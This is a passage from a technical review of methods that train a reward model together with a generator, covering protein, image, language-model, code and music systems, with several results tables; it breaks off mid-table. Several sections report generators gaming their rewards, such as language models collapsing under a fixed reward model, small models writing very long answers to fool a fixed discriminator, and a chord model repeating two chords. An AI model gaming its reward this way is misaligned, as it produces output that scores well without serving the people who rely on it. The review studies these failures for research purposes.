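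In the three-output example from the second section, a mistaken score of 0 instead of 1 cut the best output, C, to 0.008% of samples. Suppose the first batch contained 60 samples of A, 38 of B and one of C. With λ = 1 and c = 1.41, which is just large enough to offset the error, C would instead make up about 18% of the next batch. Labellers would then see C often and correct its score.

For neural networks, Uehara et al. suggest using the last layer's activations as features. Alternatively, they suggest training several networks on random resamples of the data and using the highest score.

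### How the generator remembers old reward models

The KL penalty towards the pretrained model keeps the search among feasible outputs. If the pretrained model never generates some impossible molecule, neither does the tuned one, so no query is wasted on it. The KL penalty towards the previous round's generator limits how far any single round's reward model can move the generator.

This second penalty has a side effect. Write f_i for the sum of reward model and bonus in round i, and w for β/(α + β). The exact solution for each round is

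p_i(x) ∝ p_(i−1)(x)^w · p_pre(x)^(1−w) · exp[f_i(x)/(α + β)]

With α and β constant, substituting each round's solution into the next gives

p_i(x) ∝ p_pre(x) · exp[(f_i + w·f_(i−1) + w²·f_(i−2) + …)/(α + β)]

The generator therefore still depends on the scores of every earlier reward model, even though each refit replaced the one before. Uehara and colleagues assume that α is very small, so w is close to 1. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the first reward model's scores still have 97% of the newest one's weight in round four. If the first reward model overrated an output, the generator keeps favouring that output after the labels have corrected the reward model, much as interpolation kept early damage in Wolf's experiment. With β = 0, the generator would depend only on the newest reward model, but a tiny α would then let it move very far in response to each one.

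### What the regret theorem guarantees

Uehara's team define a generator's value J as its average true reward minus α times its KL divergence from the pretrained model. Regret is the amount by which the average round falls short of some comparison generator π. With high probability, over K rounds,

J(π) − average of J(p_i) ≤ 2 · average of E[g_i(x)], with x drawn from p_i

The optimistic score is never below the true reward and exceeds it by at most twice the bonus g. The generator can therefore lose much reward only by producing outputs with a large bonus, and labelling those outputs shrinks the bonus. If the true reward is linear in d features, the bound is proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

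The proof assumes that g bounds the reward model's error everywhere in the feasible space, that fine-tuning reaches the exact optimum in each round, and that β increases from 0 in round one to (i − 1)α in round i. Under that schedule, the sum in the exponent becomes an equally weighted average of all the f_i, so by round four the first reward model's weight is a quarter.

The assumption about g is hardest to satisfy at the start. A network that has learned its features from one small batch may lack the feature that matters, and the formula then gives a low uncertainty for it. The bound is also loose for short runs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so, ignoring constants, d/√K is informative only once the number of rounds K exceeds d². The theorem uses one query per round, so this takes more than d² queries.

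### Results with and without the bonus

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on protein sequences, images and small molecules, in four rounds each. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Protein fluorescence | Image aesthetics | Molecular drug-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 2,000 | 15,360 | 10,000 |
| Fixed reward model | 3.66 | 7.22 | 0.82 |
| PPO on the true reward | 3.63 | 6.13 | 0.76 |
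| Online, without bonus or second KL penalty | 3.62 | 6.24 | 0.72 |
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 3.84 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| SEIKO, highest of several networks | 3.87 | 7.77 | 0.88 |

The fixed reward model used the whole query budget to learn from the pretrained generator's samples. It did better on all three tasks than the stripped-down online version, even though that version kept receiving labels on its own generator's samples.

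Early-stage bias would produce this pattern, since the online version's first reward model had only a quarter of the labels on proteins and molecules, and a fifteenth on images. Ordinary overoptimisation would produce it too, because nothing kept each generator close to the previous one. The stripped-down version's molecules were also less varied than those of any other method.

The experiments never remove the bonus on its own, so they don't show how much it contributed. On images it probably contributed little. The published settings use c = 0.01, which caps the linear bonus at 0.01 points, while the predictor was trained on ratings from 1 to 10. With β = 1, a bonus of that size changes an output's odds in the exact solution by at most 1% per round. The same calculation gives a maximum change of 22% for proteins and a factor of 2.7 for molecules. The second KL penalty more likely explains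 the 1.93-point gain on images.

The true rewards came from trained predictors rather than experiments. Uehara's team reported the final generators' value and diversity, but did not measure the reward model's error in any round or check whether the bonus had recovered any output that the model had underrated.

### HERO and five minutes of human judgement

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer labels, all from people, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on one prompt at a time. In each batch of 64 images, a person marks every image as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. Eight batches require 512 judgements, which take roughly five minutes at about half a second per image.

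A small network then learns a representation in which good images lie close to the best one. For cosine similarity S, training reduces

max[0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5]

averaged over pairs of a good and a bad image. (The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one and is presumably a misprint.) An image's reward is its similarity to the best image in this representation, and a policy-gradient method trains the generator on it.

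HERO computes rewards only for images that the person has just labelled. Its reward model therefore never scores unfamiliar outputs, which removes the main source of harm from a small first batch. The generator could still copy irrelevant features of the best image. On a prompt for mountains seen from a train window, one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. When Hiranaka's team gave the two tuned models a new prompt about a hiker, the images kept the same green or snowy scenery. The team present this as successful transfer, since the preferences were real, but an accidental feature of the first best image could spread in the same way. Later batches have new best images, which should correct this if they differ enough.

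HERO also stores the starting noise that produced each good image and reuses it. It starts half of the next batch near the noise of the best image and half near the noise of good images in general. Each new draw adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to stored noise with a variance of about 1, so two draws around the same stored noise have a correlation of about 0.91.

Starting every image from noise near the best image's noise can narrow the generator's output from the second batch onwards, whatever the reward model does. Hiranaka and colleagues tested this on a prompt for a black cat in a cardboard box. Success averaged 71% but varied widely between runs early in training, and they warn that the model may settle on a poor output. When only half the images started this way, success reached 75%.

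The method also needs the untuned model to produce some good images. For the four main prompts, 35–42% of its images were good. If only 1% had been, more than half of first batches would have contained no good images to learn from.

### A large preference model that did not help

As a control, Hiranaka's team fine-tuned the same generator with PickScore, a fixed reward model that had learned general image preferences from 584,000 comparisons. They ran this for 50 epochs, compared with eight for HERO. The table shows the share of successful images.

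| Prompt | No fine-tuning | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42.2% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

PickScore helped on three prompts and failed on the fourth. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in it, so the general preference conflicts with this prompt. The drop from 41.2% to 37.5% is within the noise for about 200 images, but performance clearly did not improve over 50 epochs.

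PickScore had plenty of labels, but they recorded a different preference, so its error was not early-stage bias. For a task this specific, a few hundred labels on the right question were more useful than half a million on a general one. The comparison overstates the advantage of HERO's reward, though, because HERO also used stored noise. The mountain prompt was also easy to fix without training, since a more detailed prompt written by GPT-4 raised success to 93.8%.

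Some evidence suggests that HERO's learned reward did more good than harm. When the team replaced it with the raw labels on the narcissus prompt, 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones, the success rate fell from 91% to 78%. If early errors in the representation had badly misled the generator, removing the representation should have helped. However, the comparison used only one prompt, and the team measured success rates, not the accuracy of the reward. In the main experiments, the person who trained each model also judged its images.

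On a harder task, drawing a normal human hand, HERO raised the success rate from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels. An earlier method, D3PO, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33.3%.

### SQDF and a doubling schedule of queries

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, kept SEIKO's way of learning the reward and changed how the generator learns from it. Their method, SQDF, does without a critic like the one in the third section's image experiments. A pretrained consistency model, which jumps from a noisy image to a finished one in a single step, predicts the result, and the reward model scores that prediction. With t steps left to go, the generator minimises

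−γ^(t−1) · r̂(predicted image) + α · KL

Kang's team set γ to 0.9, so the score at the first of 50 steps, where the prediction is least reliable, gets only 0.6% of the weight it gets at the last. This helps SQDF avoid errors from an untrained critic, but it doesn't make the first reward model more accurate.

When labels were scarce, Kang and colleagues followed SEIKO's image schedule, with four rounds of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries. After each round, they refit the reward model, which they call a surrogate, on all the scores so far. The first surrogate learns from under 7% of the query budget, but each new batch makes up more than half of the pooled data. They compared no other schedule, so it is unclear whether a larger first batch would have worked better.

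SQDF also keeps half-denoised images from earlier training in a replay buffer. The current surrogate rescores them at each use, so old scores do not train the generator directly. But the buffer supplies images from high-scoring runs more often. Unless the software also updates these sampling priorities, an image that was overestimated early would still be used often after the surrogate had corrected its score.

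| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, several networks | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, linear bonus | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, several networks | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

These are averages over three seeds. The methods reached similar aesthetic scores, but SEIKO's images matched their prompts far less well, as measured by ImageReward. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that SQDF is robust to inaccurate rewards. However, the true reward was an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, so a generator trained on a perfect surrogate could have matched its prompts just as poorly. SQDF also used a KL weight of 1 and SEIKO used 0.01, although these weights aren't directly comparable because the two losses are on different scales.

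Kang's team do not report the surrogate's errors or any results without a bonus. Their surrogate was a small network on the image features of CLIP, a pretrained vision model. The aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP features, which makes this true reward unusually easy to learn from a thousand labels. A surrogate trained on real measurements of a protein would probably make larger early errors.

### Training the generator on true scores only

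Several methods guide the generator with a surrogate for the true reward. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) makes a fixed number of queries per round and uses a surrogate, updated every round, to guide the policy that proposes new proteins. *TDM-R1* (2026) learns a surrogate to train image generators that need only a few denoising steps, because the true reward has no gradient.

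Other methods use the surrogate only to decide what to query. In *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026), the generator learns to imitate the proteins with the best true scores. If the surrogate overrates a protein, a query is wasted, but the error cannot directly train the generator to make similar proteins. Underestimates are still a problem, because a protein that the surrogate rejects never gets a true score.

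*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) addresses this with Thompson sampling. Ten networks score each candidate, giving a mean μ and a spread σ. The method draws a random score for each candidate from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, then queries the candidates with the highest draws. Suppose one molecule has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, and another has μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3. A rule based on the mean would always choose the first, but with Thompson sampling the second gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time. If all ten networks underrated the second molecule in the same way, its σ would be small and it would almost never get the higher draw.

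These experiments, unlike SEIKO's, tested the method with one component removed at a time, on six tasks that involved binding small molecules to proteins and three that involved improving proteins. On the protein tasks, Thompson sampling gave the clearest gain. On the small-molecule tasks, the largest effect came from a term that subtracts the log of the generator's current probability for a molecule from the molecule's log reward, which favours good molecules that the generator rarely makes. The experiments measured the best reward found for a given number of queries, not the surrogate's accuracy. The true rewards were again learned predictors. The full method gained most where good molecules were unlikely under the pretrained generator, which would be expected if its main benefit were to recover outputs like C in the three-output example.

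## Language models trained together with their own reward model

The methods in the previous section kept querying the true reward, so new scores could correct an early mistake. Developers of language models often train the reward model on a signal that is easier to obtain, such as a rule that checks answers, a comparison with an older version of the generator, or the generator's own judgments. Whether an early error lasts then depends on how well this substitute matches the true reward. Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a system in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

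### A rule that is reliable in one direction

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with the known one. Math-Verify, a widely used checker of this kind, rejects many correct solutions because it cannot read their format. On a benchmark of 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, though 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

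In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined this rule with a learned reward model that handles unusual formats better. This 1.5-billion-parameter model takes the problem, the reference answer and the solution as input. Before the joint training, they trained it on 58,700 solutions from 11 other language models, keeping only those on which Math-Verify and a second language model agreed.

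1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software picks one solution at random from those that the rule accepts.
3. An assistant model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if the rule still accepts it.
4. The generator trains on the scores from step 1.
5. The reward model trains on the pairs of correct and altered solutions, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

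The generator therefore always trains on scores the reward model gave before its latest correction. The critique-grading system in the first section used the opposite order. This one-step delay probably matters little when the reward model has already learned from tens of thousands of solutions, but it would matter more for a reward model that started without any.

Using altered solutions as bad examples avoids a labelling problem. On the benchmark, 28% of the solutions that the rule rejected were correct, so using the generator's own rejected solutions would have taught the reward model to penalise unusual formats. However, tricks that the generator has discovered never appear directly among the bad examples. The reward model also gets no correction on problems that the generator cannot yet solve, because a problem with no accepted solution produces no pair. Such problems are likely to be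 most common at the start of a run.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, for two small generators.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The five scores that Hong and colleagues list for Qwen with the fixed reward model average 29.2, not 38.9, so one of their figures must be wrong. The generator collapsed either way.)

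With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on one benchmark first rose to about 58%, then collapsed around step 120 as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The collapse looks like overoptimisation rather than early-stage bias, since the reward model had been trained on plenty of varied data before the run. The experiment shows that online updates can stop a generator from exploiting a reward model, but it doesn't test whether they correct errors from a small first batch.

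The updated reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7%, hardly above the 89.4% it had before the run. A developer who checked only this figure could barely have told a reward model that ruined the generator from one that improved it. Cooper beat the rule alone by only half a point, so the rule could have produced most of the gain without a learned reward model.

### Comparing the newer generator with the older one

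Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule with the assumption that training improves the generator. They first tune the generator with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the reward model. The old and new generators then answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new generator's answers. The generator trains again with the updated reward model.

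This procedure might not correct an early error. If the first reward model overrates long answers, the first update makes the generator's answers longer, and the next reward model learns from pairs in which the longer answer is usually labeled as better. Collecting more pairs would only repeat the error. The method's convergence proof assumes that these labels are unbiased, which would be false in this case.

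Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. They discard a pair if the old reward model scores the newer answer lower by at least one standard deviation, and they keep the generator checkpoint that wins most often against its predecessor. But the old reward model is also used to decide which checkpoint wins, so neither safeguard can detect that model's consistent errors.

Even so, the method worked well over two updates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat instructions judged by GPT-4, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the generator. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, the method scored 38.4% and DPO scored 34.7%. The starting reward model was one of the best of its size, so there may have been little early error to pass on.

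In a longer run, which divided the generator's prompts into four iterations, the AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.9% in the third iteration and fell to 40.3% in the fourth. The reward model still preferred the fourth generator's answers to the third's in 57.7% of comparisons. A rule to stop training when this rate fell below 60% caught the decline, but such a threshold can't be set from the reward model's preferences alone, because they favored the worse generator.

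#### What the first-round data did

In the main experiment, the reward model trained on a mixture of pairs from the generator's first update, which the original reward model had labeled, and pairs that compared newer answers with older ones. Using only the first-update pairs lowered the final generator's score by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, relative to the mixture. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not decline significantly.

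This more likely happened because the reward model learned too little than because early samples did harm. The labels repeated the reward model's own earlier judgements, so the generator began its second update with a reward model much like the original. Training only on the newer-versus-older pairs also gave a worse generator than training on the mixture. As in Wolf's experiment, the early data were worth keeping as long as newer data were added.

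Another of the team's results is more relevant to early-stage bias. After its first update, the reward model's RewardBench score rose from 86.4 to 95.8 on reasoning but fell from 87.8 to 85.1 on safety, with smaller drops on both chat categories. After the second update, the safety score returned to 87.8. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial generator was weaker outside reasoning, so comparisons of its outputs were poor training data in those categories, and that the data improved as the generator did. If so, the early samples caused an error and later ones removed it. But they did not test this explanation, and each update restarted the reward model from its original weights, so the error could not persist in those weights.

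### One adapter for writing code and judging it

Some developers train a single model to both write answers and evaluate them, instead of using a separate reward model. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested a version of this on a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They froze its original weights and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the total.

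Both conditions used 311 short Python problems and rewarded programs for the share of unit tests they passed. In the first condition, the model learned only from this reward. In the second, it also trained on its own programs through two additional tasks. It learned to pick the working program from a pair, and to write a correct program when given a failing one and its error message. The repair task had 20 times the weight of the comparison task, and both tasks updated the adapter used to generate the code.

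| Condition | Training pass rate | HumanEval | KL from original model | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 79.6% | 0 | – |
| Tests only, iteration 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 | about 180 |
| With reuse, iteration 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 0.0003 | 185 |
| With reuse, iteration 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 | 95 |
| With reuse, iteration 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.0957 | 86 |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that the model never trained on. In the reuse condition, the training pass rate rose by ten points over the run while the HumanEval score fell. By iteration 5, the model's KL divergence from the original was 34 times that of the model trained only on tests, even though its KL penalty was stronger. It had also become slightly worse at the repair task, fixing 3 of 36 failing programs at the end of the run, compared with 4 of 34 for the original model.

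Early reward error cannot explain this drift, because unit tests, not the model's learned judgements, supplied the reward throughout. Batjargal and Tomuro attribute the drift to the shared weights. They argue that choosing between two programs takes a single token and writing one takes many, so the two tasks may pull the adapter in different directions. The fall in program length fits this explanation. But the reuse condition also involved more updates, and they ran no comparison with the same number of updates on tests alone, so extra training may account for part of the drift. With one random seed per condition, the HumanEval gap of about four problems at iteration 5 could be due to chance, but the KL difference is much harder to explain that way.

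They propose giving the judging tasks their own adapter, which would test their explanation. In systems where the learned judgements do supply the reward, separate weights would also let a developer restart the reward model without resetting the generator.

### When the majority answer becomes the reward

The generator's own confidence is the reward signal least tied to the truth. In self-rewarding training, a model answers the same question several times without access to the correct answer, and each response is rewarded for agreeing with the others. Under the simplest rule, the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to the fraction of responses that reached it.

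Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure two properties of such rewards. For a question with G responses, let r_i be the reward that training uses for response i, let r*_i be 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and let r̃_i be the reward that the model which wrote it would have given it alone. Then

reward noise rate = (1/G) · Σ |r_i − r*_i|

self-feedback bias rate = 1 − (1/G) · Σ |r_i − r̃_i|

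The noise rate is the average error in the reward. The self-feedback bias rate measures how much the reward depends on the model, and equals 1 whenever a single model supplies its own reward by voting.

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving 42 nine times, 48 five times and 40 twice, and the correct answer is 48. Majority voting gives the nine 42s a reward of 1 and the other answers a reward of 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, a noise rate of 0.875. Training then makes 42 more likely and 48 less likely, because the average reward is 9/16 and 42 is rewarded above it and 48 below it. If the next 16 responses contain twelve 42s, three 48s and one 40, the noise rate rises to 0.94. The softer rule has a lower noise rate on the first set of responses, 0.55, but it also favours 42.

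If most of the model's initial answers had been 48, the same process would have taught it the correct answer. So the starting model's most common answer determines the result, unless learning on other questions changes it. The next table shows this for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic test.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
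| None (starting model) | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote, one model | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Several models, two | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Several models, four | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Correct answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |

The starting model could solve 89% of the problems within 16 attempts. After training on its own majority vote, its average accuracy rose, but it could solve only 60% within 16 attempts. Many correct answers had become very rare, like output C in the second section's example, because the reward underrated them while they were still in the minority. Training on correct answers did not have this effect, so the cause was the reward and not reinforcement learning in general.

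Self-rewarding training has no fresh labels to correct overestimated rewards, which Tan and colleagues found more harmful than underestimated ones. In one experiment, they used the true answers to correct a random fraction of the overestimates. Correcting 10% of them raised final accuracy from 57.6% to 66.6%, and correcting half raised it to 83.1%. Correcting all the underestimates gave 74.8%. Part of this difference arises because overrated answers are at least as common as underrated correct ones whenever the majority is wrong. But overestimates were also more harmful in simulations with the same total noise. The 10% result suggests that even occasional labels could help.

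#### Voting with several models

The team's remedy, RLER, trains several copies of the model on different questions and pools their responses. The reward blends the two voting rules, giving more weight to the strict majority rule when the copies are confident and to the softer one when they aren't. RLER also drops some responses from training, mainly those whose rewards look unreliable. After training, the team merges the copies into one model.

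On the arithmetic test, pooling the votes of several models accounted for most of the improvement. It raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6% without the other two changes, which then brought it to 71.5%. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.5% with two copies, compared with 35.3% for the best single-model method and 38.9% for training on correct answers. (The "6.2%" improvement in the abstract is relative and corresponds to 2.2 points.)

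The copies start from identical weights, so at first they make the same mistakes. In the two-copy runs, the pooled vote was initially only 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy. The advantage grew to 4.9 points by 40% of the way through training, then shrank to 2.1 points. Pooling therefore protects least against errors at the start of a run, when the initial majority answer is first used as the reward.

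The error in this loop starts in the generator and carries over into the reward. It doesn't meet the definition of early-stage bias, because more samples from the same model would only measure the wrong majority answer more precisely. But it shows what can happen to an early error when nothing outside the loop can correct it.

### Revising the reward system after a comparison

Stories and role-play have neither a reference answer nor a majority answer. For these tasks, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI agent revise the reward during training. A 27-billion-parameter language model scores the generator's outputs against written criteria, and a program combines the scores. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.4, can change the criteria, the scoring method or how the program combines the scores. For example, it can replace a quality score with a penalty for a specific flaw.

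Every five training steps, the agent reads recent outputs and their scores, diagnoses a problem and proposes several revisions to the reward system. The current system and each revision then score the same recent outputs, by default from 12 prompts that include high-scoring, low-scoring and random cases. A revision must run without errors, must not lower any of six diagnostic measures by 0.05 or more, and must still give different scores to different outputs. If no revision improves on the current system, that system stays in use.

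At step 25 of a writing run, the agent found that the scores for each prompt were too close together and that the generator was producing template-like text. The chosen revision tightened three of the six criteria to penalise placeholder text, unsupported detail and visible word counts. On 48 recent outputs, the standard deviation of the scores rose only from 0.067 to 0.073.

These comparisons use no human labels. They can show that a revision changes the scores as the agent intended, but not that the agent's diagnosis is correct. Whether the scores reflect true quality depends on the judgement of a model much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter generator. For the final evaluation, the team averaged the scores of three other language models.

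| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Initial criteria, fixed throughout | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, unable to reject every revision | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| Final EvoRS system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The option to keep the current system raised the role-play score by 1.8 points, so some of the agent's revisions were probably harmful. In a separate check, the rate of predefined reward-hacking patterns in the writing outputs fell from 7.7% before training to 6.5% with EvoRS, but rose to between 10.1% and 14.7% with four competing methods.

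The last row of the table is the most relevant to early errors. EvoRS started with the same simple criteria as the fixed system in the second row, yet it finished well ahead of a generator that had the final, more developed reward system from the first step. Any errors in the initial criteria did not prevent a good result, perhaps because the agent could start revising the criteria after five steps.

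The comparison is also a version of the third section's relearning test, and on role-play the new generator ended slightly below the starting model. The final system may have guided an untuned generator poorly. Or it may have guided the generator well at first and then become exploitable, because it scored all 120 steps, whereas in the EvoRS run it scored only the last part of training. Li and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by scoring checkpoints from the fixed run to see whether the generator improved before it declined.

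## Discriminators used as reward models

A developer with no answer key and no labellers may still have thousands of good examples, such as published songs or a stronger model's answers. The developer can train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an output is one of these examples or came from the generator, and reward the generator for outputs that the discriminator rates as likely to be real examples. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which researchers introduced in 2014 and applied to reinforcement learning in 2016.

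### What the score measures

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that output x is real. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the standard pair of formulas. The discriminator minimises

−E_real[ln D(x)] − E_gen[ln(1 − D(x))]

where the averages run over real examples and generated samples, and the generator's reward is

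−ln(1 − D(x))

For any one output, the loss is smallest at D = p_real/(p_real + p_gen), where p_real and p_gen are the output's probabilities among the real examples and the generator's samples. Substituting this into the reward gives

ln(1 + p_real/p_gen)

The ideal reward is high for outputs the generator makes too rarely and low for those it makes too often. If the generator's distribution matches the target distribution, every output gets the same reward, ln 2 (about 0.69).

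Because the ideal reward changes whenever the generator does, the discriminator has to train during the run. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and continually trained discriminators while training small language models to write like GPT-5-Chat, whose answers served as the real examples. When the discriminator was trained for two epochs on the small model's answers and then fixed, the small model began gaming the reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. Answer length still drifted in one 7-billion-parameter model, from an average of 345 tokens to 414, while GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329.

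Like the rule-checked answers in the previous section, the real examples anchor the reward because the generator cannot change them. In the second section's three-output example, a mistaken score cut the best output, C, to 0.008% of samples. Suppose C makes up 2% of the real examples, as it did of the untuned generator's output. An ideal discriminator would then give C a reward of about 5.5, compared with 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, because C is much more common among the real examples than in the generator's samples.

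This corrects the score, but the generator would still need about 12,000 samples to produce C once and receive the reward. The extra reward would also disappear once C was back at 2%, even though C is by far the best output. A discriminator trains the generator to match the mix of real examples, including the mediocre ones, so developers often combine the discriminator with a task reward.

### Easy wins and irrelevant cues

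A discriminator can use any feature that separates the generator's outputs from the reference examples, including one unrelated to the task. If it relies on length, a language model can adjust the length of its outputs until they match the examples, and the discriminator must then be trained to detect another difference. Some features are beyond the generator's control. Żołna's team trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators, and in one test they made the gripper a different colour in the demonstrations. A standard discriminator's reward became less useful because no movement of the arm could change the colour.

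Their remedy uses the first frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. Any difference between real and generated frames at that point is irrelevant to the task, so they penalise the discriminator for telling the two apart. They expect irrelevant cues to do more harm as the robot improves, because the relevant differences disappear and leave only the irrelevant ones. This is a poor example of early-stage bias because the harm is expected to grow later in training, although the cues are available from the start.

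An early discriminator may also distinguish generated outputs from real ones too easily. If it gives two poor outputs D values of 0.001 and 0.01, their rewards differ by only 0.009, even though the discriminator scores one as ten times as likely to be real. Rescaling rewards within a group enlarges that gap, but it also enlarges noise of the same size.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, seemed to encounter this problem. They trained a simulated robot to put objects on a plate, using recordings of a better robot policy as the real examples. They first updated the discriminator 100 times per step, and it reached nearly 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, while the robot's success rate stayed at about 25%. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy was 70–80% didn't help. Success reached 68.8% only when they raised the robot policy's learning rate to 25 times that of an earlier failed run with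 the same discriminator settings. The runs also differed in length, so the comparison is loose, but much of the problem probably came from the policy's training rather than the reward.

Ye, Dong and colleagues offer better evidence that a poor start can matter. They normally warm up both networks for one epoch, during which the generator imitates the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. On held-out chat prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the generator's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Imitation alone scored 49.2, so two further epochs with a discriminator that had not been warmed up added almost nothing, even though it trained on fresh answers throughout. The gaps are only one or two points, no repeated runs are reported, and the discriminator that skipped the warm-up also trained less in total.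 The test shows that early training matters, but not that a particular set of first samples caused the harm.

A discriminator can also fall behind the generator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can happen with only one discriminator update per generator step, making the reward noisy and easy to game. Its method therefore uses several updates per step, limits extreme rewards and keeps older samples in the training data.

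Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested the use of older samples separately. Their discriminator trains on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its ideal score is ln(p_real/p_gen) plus a constant. Suppose the teacher writes in style A 80% of the time and style B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores for A and B then differ by ln 16, or 2.77. If half the student samples come from slightly older versions that used each style equally, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so a sudden shift in the student changes the reward less.

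Filling half of each discriminator batch with older samples raised average chat scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the method Ye, Dong and colleagues used, across two student models and three judges. The older samples steady the reward, but they come from only about the last 16 steps, so samples from the start of the run are soon dropped.

### Chords for a live melody

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody while a musician plays it. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note that the chord will accompany. They first trained it to imitate real songs, then applied 1,000 PPO updates.

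The task reward came from eight fixed networks. Four measured how well a chord sequence matched the melody, and four estimated whether the two came from the same song or from a random pairing. Rules subtracted points for faults such as long silences or playing one chord more than four times in a row.

The generator exploited this reward by relying on a few simple chords that scored well. A musician who tried ReaLchords, an earlier system trained in much the same way, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords would also get around the repetition rule. The eight networks had been trained on real songs before the run, so their weakness was not early-stage bias.

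Wu's team added a discriminator that compares the generator's chord sequences with those in real songs, without seeing the melody. Its reward, −ln(1 − D), has the same weight as the task reward. They update it on a two-phase schedule:

- During the first 200 PPO updates, the discriminator trains once after every five.
- From then on, it trains only when the average adversarial reward over the last three PPO updates is above 1.0.

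By the formula for the ideal reward, an up-to-date discriminator would never give the generator's samples an average reward above 0.69. An average above 1.0 therefore means that the discriminator is out of date and needs more training. Otherwise it stays frozen, which gives the generator a stable reward to learn from.

The discriminator trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the other 800 updates, so about 60% of its training took place in the first fifth of the run. The condition also makes early underrating harder to correct than early overrating. If the discriminator overrates some trick, the generator exploits it, the average reward rises and the discriminator resumes training. If it underrates good chord sequences, the average stays low, so the discriminator stays frozen and keeps its error. None of the ablations changes the schedule, so it is unclear how often this happens.

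In simulation, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
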